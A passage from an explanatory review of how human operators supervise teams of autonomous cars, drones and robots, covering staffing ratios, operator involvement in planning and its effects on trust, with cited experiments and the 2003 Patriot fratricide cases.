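The assistant is therefore busy about 60 per cent of the time, nearly always with one car, and does not have to track the other 19. A fleet figure may also include cars that are parked or charging. A drone supervisor with 20 aircraft in the air has a harder job if they are responsible for noticing trouble in all of them.

Companies can also share requests among a group of assistants. With one assistant for 20 cars, the chance that two or more cars need help at once, so that at least one has to wait, is about 12 per cent. With ten assistants for 200 cars, the ratio is the same, but the chance that more than ten cars need help at once is only about 4 per cent. Part of the higher ratio in a large fleet may therefore come from pooling rather than from better software or more capable staff.

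The calculation assumes that cars need help independently of one another. That assumption failed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars could treat a junction without working lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Within minutes, there were too many requests for a ratio that works on a normal day. Answers were delayed, and stationary cars added to the traffic jams.

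In ordinary traffic, these ratios depend largely on reliability, because more reliable cars need help less often. An assistant's trust has less influence than it does in a drone control room, because the software triggers the requests for help. An assistant who distrusts the software may take longer over each request but does not create extra ones. The company's confidence in the software matters more, since its engineers set the confidence level the software must reach before a car proceeds without help. Staffing figures do not show how much the assistants trust the cars.

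### Uncrewed escort aircraft

The lowest ratios are in air combat, where the supervisor is also flying. The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to accompany its fighters. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, gave a planning figure of two per fighter, or 1,000 for 500 fighters. This was an assumption for estimating costs, and he did not present it as the most a pilot could manage.

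Flight tests have used similar ratios. In 2025 the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E each directed two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones in a training exercise, and later that year an F-22 pilot directed one MQ-20 drone from a tablet in the cockpit. The drones flew themselves, following the pilots' commands.

Such tests show that the radio link and controls work, but they give little evidence of how many drones a pilot could direct in a fight. Workload is an obvious constraint, because the pilot also has to fly a fighter. Communications may be another, because an enemy can jam the link, and a drone that loses contact must continue alone or return to base. The simulator study of distrust among fighter pilots used four escorts, twice Kendall's planning figure, but its pilots had a much simpler job than they would in a real fight.

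## How taking part in planning affects trust

Even when software flies the vehicles, the operator may have a large or small part in planning. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* cites the 2002 experiment for the claim that taking an active part improved trust, although participants in that experiment mostly dealt with single actions rather than plans. Later experiments cover more kinds of planning, but most of them measured performance, workload or confidence instead of trust. Two that did measure trust found that it did not rise when operators were more involved.

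### Four ways of taking part

Suppose the four-drone team is searching for the lost walkers, and the software drafts a new plan after the message about the river. The operator could take part in four ways.

| Kind of involvement | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| Approving | Accepts or rejects the whole plan |
| Editing | Moves drone 1 to the river bank and keeps the rest |
| Setting goals | Tells the planner to value the river bank more than open fields, and lets it work out the routes |
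| Delegating | Lets the software reroute drones without asking, but keeps the decision to leave the search area |

Taking part in planning might raise trust because the operator understands the plan better, can correct it, or feels partly responsible for the result. Approval offers the least of these benefits, because it gives the operator a reason to read the plan and a way to stop it, but only editing lets them correct it. Setting goals makes the plan more likely to match what the operator wants, though they may still not know why a particular drone went north. An operator who chooses how much to delegate can keep the jobs they don't trust the software to do.

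Involvement can also lower trust. An operator who reads every plan closely will find more faults, and if the plans are poor, trust ought to fall. But people may be too lenient towards a plan they helped to make. An operator with a veto may also report high trust only because the veto makes them feel safe, and might not trust the same software to act alone.

### Approving or vetoing actions

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives the fullest account of the MIT experiment that Cummings and Mitchell later used to study waiting times. Participants supervised four simulated attack drones, and three people used each version of the software.

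| Version | Level of automation | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | Listed targets and deadlines in a table |
| Passive | 2 | Showed them on a coloured timeline |
| Active | 4 | Also marked busy periods and suggested delaying some deadlines |
| Super active | 6 | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds |

The super active version is management-by-exception. No version was strictly management-by-consent, but Mitchell and colleagues treat the active one as the nearest equivalent.

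Management-by-exception performed best on several measures. In the harder session, its overall scores were significantly better than the active version's (*p* = 0.032), but not significantly better than those of the other two. Drones also spent the least time waiting for the operator's attention under management-by-exception. This roughly reverses the 2002 result, in which management-by-consent performed best. Mitchell and colleagues had not expected the active version, whose users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, to do so badly.

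They also warn in their summary that management-by-exception led to more strikes on friendly targets. The veto may have been too weak a safeguard, but the evidence for this is very thin. Out of roughly 60 opportunities, participants struck eight wrong targets, seven of them in the harder session. In each case, a message with a sound alert had already taken the target off the list. The number of wrong strikes did not differ significantly between versions (*p* = 0.878), and it was relatively high even in the manual group, whose members fired every weapon themselves.

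Observers rated situation awareness highest under management-by-exception, but they based the ratings partly on missed targets and delays at targets. Automatic firing reduces both, even if the operator is looking elsewhere. The researchers also asked participants questions about the mission, but dropped the answers because they did not match the observers' ratings.

Mitchell and colleagues did not measure trust, so it can only be inferred from behavior. The management-by-exception group answered chat messages about as slowly as the manual group, which suggests that its members had little attention to spare. Mitchell and colleagues think these members were working hard to keep track of actions they were not carrying out. If so, they were not simply letting the software run unmonitored, but three people are too few to establish that.

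The experiment also provides little evidence about planning. Participants in all four groups had to change routes, reassign targets and steer drones away from new threats. With the super active version, they no longer handled the routine firing of weapons but still did the replanning. Someone could therefore do well under management-by-exception while taking a full part in planning.

### Editing plans and asking for new ones

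Users can edit deadlines too much. Those with the active version asked for more changes than the other groups did. They often kept asking until the last possible moment, even though late requests were unlikely to be approved, and they seldom considered how a change would affect later targets. Users of the manual version changed only the deadlines they were about to miss, and their scores were about average.

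Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, studied how often an operator should consider a new plan. Participants supervised a mixed team of vehicles that used software to divide up tasks and choose routes. The software prompted participants to consider new plans at one of three rates. Rapid replanning could cause high workload, and the team then performed worse.

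Performance also depended on whether operators replanned when the software prompted them. Some operators ignored the prompts and asked for new plans in quick succession when they chose. They had more work, and their vehicles achieved less. People who played video games tended to cooperate more with the software and got better results.

In one sense, the operators who ignored the prompts took a larger part in planning than those who followed them, because they decided when it happened, but they did not benefit from this. However, Clare later found that operators in the best missions intervened more often than those in the worst. Both findings can hold if the kind of intervention matters. Marking an area to search gives the planner new information, whereas asking for another plan half a minute after the last one may give it nothing new to work with and leaves the operator with another plan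 to read.

The 2010 study is only indirect evidence about trust. Cummings and colleagues found that poor performance was associated with negative attitudes towards drones in general, but a person can dislike drones and still think a particular scheduler is competent. The researchers also did not assign people to follow or ignore the prompts. Distrust could have led some operators to ignore them, but so could a poor understanding of the software, which would also explain the poor results.

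### Setting the planner's goals

A planner chooses between plans by scoring each one. The formula for the score is called the objective function, and its weights set how much each goal counts. Suppose the planner for the lost walkers is comparing two plans and rates each from 0 to 1 on two goals.

| | Searching new areas | Rechecking earlier sightings | Score if only new areas count | Score if both count equally |
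|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| Plan B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 |

If the planner gives weight only to new areas, it picks plan A. An operator who cares about the earlier sightings will see this as a mistake, even though the planner calculated correctly. Changing the weights removes the disagreement without changing the quality of the software. Some of what looks like unreliability is therefore a difference in aims, which is a good reason to expect that control over goals would raise trust.

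Clare's 2010 thesis, *Dynamic human-computer collaboration in real-time unmanned vehicle scheduling*, tested the idea with 30 people. In one version of the software, the planner's objective function was fixed. In another, the operator could choose one goal at a time for the planner. In a third, the operator could choose any combination of goals, all weighted equally.

Operators rated their own performance and confidence highest when they could combine goals. They also changed the goals less often, were more aware of the situation and had more spare attention. Those limited to one goal did better at whatever they had chosen, such as finding new targets, but sometimes broke the rules of engagement, for example by destroying a target without permission. A planner given only one goal doesn't plan for the others, so the operator has to manage them.

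Clare found no significant difference in overall system performance or workload between the fixed objective function and the adjustable ones. People who could combine goals therefore felt more successful without getting detectably better results. Confidence in one's own work is different from trust in the planner, but if trust behaved the same way, control over goals would raise it more than the results justified.

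### Choosing how much to delegate

Either the operator or the software can decide how much to automate at a given moment. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a US Air Force experiment that compared the two approaches. In some missions, the software raised or lowered the automation of an image-checking task according to how well the participant was doing. In others, the same participants set the level themselves and could change it at any time.

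When participants set the level of automation themselves, they did slightly better at a separate task of noticing changes on the screen. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that making the choice kept them alert. But they also took slightly longer to check images, which fits the idea that managing the automation adds work. The published summary covers speed and accuracy but not trust ratings, so it doesn't show whether setting the level made people trust the software more.

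The level of automation a person chooses is also an unreliable measure of their trust, because the choice partly reflects personality. Highly extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level, at which the software acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted participants chose a level that required their consent.

Letting operators set the level of automation separately for each task has another drawback. In related Air Force experiments, participants first assigned new jobs to the drones and then rerouted the drones. They worked faster when the two tasks had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. With mixed levels, they were also more likely to act on a false idea of what the software was doing. The researchers set the levels in those experiments. Operators who chose the levels themselves might remember them better, but they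 would still have a lot to remember if they set different levels for many tasks.

To find out whether choosing the level of automation affects trust, researchers would have to separate the effect of choosing from the effect of the level chosen. Ruff and Calhoun recommend a "yoked" design for a similar question about software that adjusts its own level. In a yoked study of trust, one person would choose the levels, and a partner would get the same levels at the same moments without choosing them. If the first person trusted the software more, the amount of automation could not explain the difference.

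#### Plays

A "playbook" interface lets the operator delegate several actions at once. As in team sports, a play is a named set of actions, such as "return to base". The software works out the steps, and the operator can usually adjust the play before it starts.

The Air Force showed 19 drone operators a prototype called FLEX-IT, which let them move between flying by hand, intermediate controls and spoken plays. Their favourable ratings and comments are evidence that they liked the idea, but not that they trusted the software in a mission. A later test of one intermediate control found that people could usually lay out a complex path for a drone in less than a minute. Ruff and Calhoun estimate that this took about 90 per cent less attention than flying the path by hand.

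In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, NASA researchers Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues measured trust in a simulation with ten certified drone pilots. Each pilot used plays to manage four drones mapping a wildfire. In half of the missions, an assistant continually estimated the risk to the mission and recommended plays. In the other half, pilots had to notice problems and choose plays unaided.

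| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 4.55 | 4.33 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 20.9 | 22.4 |
| Pilots who responded to a draining battery | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Pilots who responded to falling visibility | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Neither trust nor workload differed significantly between the two conditions. Trust was so high in both that it had little room to rise, and Dulchinos and colleagues were unsure whether pilots were rating the assistant or the whole control station. With ten pilots, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

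In the test, pilots could hand over part of the planning, letting the assistant spot problems and propose responses, without a detectable change in trust. The test does not show whether plays raise trust, because pilots had them in both conditions. The assistant clearly helped pilots notice problems, but nine of the ten followed its recommendations, and only half previewed the play first. Accepting the recommendations was sensible because they suited the problems, but this also means it is not known how many pilots would have caught a bad one.

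### Gaining trust by giving up control

Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory Tracking*, found more trust when people had less control. In their experiment, 24 people guided a robot arm along a moving path on a screen while tapping a rhythm. The computer blended the participant's input with its own:

arm position = *γ* × (computer's position) + (1 − *γ*) × (participant's position)

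The participant had most of the control when *γ* was 0.2, and the computer did when *γ* was 0.8. Trust was significantly higher at 0.8, on both a standard questionnaire and a single question. Participants also rated their workload lower at 0.8, although their tapping and pupil movements showed no clear change.

The formula helps to explain the result. The computer aimed exactly at the right point, so if a participant's hand was 2.5 cm off, the blended target was 2 cm off at the low setting and only 0.5 cm off at the high one. The measured errors averaged 2.2 and 0.8 cm, and people who tracked the path less accurately tended to trust the robot less. Pan and colleagues accept that participants may simply have liked better performance. The experiment involved one robot, and nobody had to plan the path. It is good evidence that control over movement isn't necessary for trust when the automation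 is excellent, but it doesn't show what would happen to trust if a planner made mistakes.

Experienced operators of a search-and-rescue robot team described a similar change. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) covers 16 missions with real robots, four of which were earlier runs in caves. The other 12 formed six pairs. In each pair, an operator first directed three or four robots through a course, then watched them search it on their own. The robots had to find objects such as ropes, helmets and dummies representing survivors.

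Overall, teams with an active operator found more objects and covered more ground. On some courses, though, the robots did nearly as well alone. In two pairs of missions on one course, the robots alone detected 14 and 16 of the 16 objects, compared with 15 and 16 when an operator directed them.

In interviews, operators said that watching the robots work alone had raised their trust and made them less inclined to step in. One operator recalled that in the past "you just want to take over because you don't trust them". The operator described a cave run in which operators took over because they lacked confidence and made robots roll over, damaging their hardware. The same operator thought newcomers should first learn what the robots could do alone.

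The operators also said that they did not always understand why the robots behaved as they did, even after a successful mission. Their trust had grown more than their understanding, so understanding the plan can't be the only way to build trust, and seeing good results was apparently enough.

Robinson and colleagues learned about trust from interviews, not from ratings before and after. The operators had directed the robots on the same course before they watched, so they could compare the results. A newcomer who only watched might learn less. If the robots had performed badly, watching them would presumably have lowered trust, and rightly so.

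### What approval costs

Approving and editing plans takes more of an operator's time as the team grows, but setting goals doesn't have to. Suppose each drone submits a new plan 12 times an hour and the operator takes 20 seconds to read each one. Reading and approving plans then takes 4 minutes an hour for each drone. If the operator also edits one plan in four, and each edit takes an extra minute, the total rises to 7 minutes for each drone. An operator who instead sets goals four times an hour, for a minute each time, spends 4 minutes an hour however many drones there are.

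| Minutes of work per hour | 4 drones | 12 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every plan | 16 | 48 |
| Approving every plan and editing one in four | 28 | 84 |
| Setting goals for the whole team | 4 | 4 |

With 12 drones, approving and editing plans would take 84 minutes an hour, so the operator would have to let plans wait, stop editing or approve some unread. These numbers are invented, and an operator who only sets goals still has to watch the results. But taking part in every plan soon uses up the time the operator has for each vehicle.

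Highly automated planning can take longer when the operator checks it properly. In another of the Air Force experiments that Ruff and Calhoun describe, participants supervised one or three drones and chose routes using software that was sometimes wrong. They took longer when the level of automation was high because they were verifying the software's answers.

People may stop checking plans over time. In a later experiment in the same series, participants who used a highly automated route planner missed an error that came after a run of correct routes. When they did more of the routing themselves, the planner's reliability had less effect on their performance. Working on a plan therefore seems to protect against automation bias better than being asked to approve one, though it takes more work.

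*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* describes Dunlap's experiments with combat aircraft that proposed targets and routes. The operator could accept a plan, reject it or submit another. This gave operators a large formal role in planning, but they came to accept proposals out of habit, and wrong attacks increased with more automation. The review does not report trust ratings, so the habit might have come from trust, haste or boredom.

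#### The Patriot missile cases

Operators of the Patriot air-defence system were even less involved when it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. They had only about 15 seconds to veto a launch. According to MIT Technology Review, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, found that operators "were trained to trust the system's software" in a largely automatic procedure designed for heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired few missiles, and many friendly aircraft were in the air.

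The two losses made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. That matches two out of 11, if the other nine were the Iraqi missiles Patriot is thought to have destroyed. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the Army's researchers recommended more effective operator control and more expert crews. According to SpaceNews, the board also wanted "more operator involvement and control", which would require new software, displays and training.

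In this case, the experts recommended involvement to reduce excessive trust, whereas the claim drawn from the 2002 experiment is that involvement raises trust. Both could be right if involvement helps operators calibrate their trust, so that they trust good software more and bad software less. But an operator needs time and information to judge each decision. A crew that had to approve every launch within 15 seconds, using the same confusing displays, might have approved the same two launches.

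Patriot is also only partly a case of automation bias. The system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and a report published by CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. Even crews who doubted the software would have had little other information to rely on.

### Planning in ordinary language

Some planners now accept instructions in ordinary language. This is mostly a form of goal-setting, because the operator says what they want and the software works out how to do it. If the software shows its plan before the vehicles move, the operator can also approve or edit it. This lets the operator catch misunderstandings, since "check the river first" could mean the near bank, both banks or the water itself.

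The results so far mostly concern speed and effort. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes a system that combines a language model with temporal logic, a formal way of stating the order and timing of tasks. Compared with planning by hand, the system raised average plan quality from 7.9 to 9.0 and cut non-experts' planning time from 101 seconds to 48. In another comparison, it cut the average number of times a person had to interact with the swarm from 3.49 to 0.79.

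Experts interacted with the planner 1.1 times on average, compared with 0.3 for non-experts. Their plans were also better, at 9.8. Closer involvement may have improved the plans, but experts would probably have made better plans anyway. The reported measures cover quality, time and workload, but not trust.

If people trust plans because they helped to make them, such a system should reduce trust by cutting their involvement by three quarters, but if they trust plans that work, its better plans should increase trust. A useful experiment would collect trust ratings after both good and bad plans, and record whether operators spotted the bad ones.

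A little evidence comes from interviews in *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026) with people who had directed several robots in ordinary language. They liked being able to give a command and turn to something else. Fast, efficient action strengthened their trust, and slow responses could erode it. But speed is a poor guide to whether a plan is right, and a planner that pauses to ask which bank the operator meant might lose trust by being careful.

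Other systems have not yet been tested with users. *UAV-SwarmAgent* turns one typed sentence into a mission for several drones, and a planned study will compare it with setting waypoints by hand. The study is meant to measure planning time, workload and how well people detect errors, but not trust. The error measure would help to show whether operators check how the software interpreted their sentence.

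Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, take a more visual approach for fighter pilots who manage several drones. Their display shows alternative plans side by side, with ratings for expected success, risk and how well each plan meets the mission's goals. In their example, a missile battery appears near a target airfield, and the pilot must choose between two new plans for eight drones. The pilot can also adapt a plan and tell the planner which aims matter most. Fighter pilots helped design the display but have not yet evaluated it. An evaluation could show whether pilots use the ratings to question a plan or just pick the highest-rated one.
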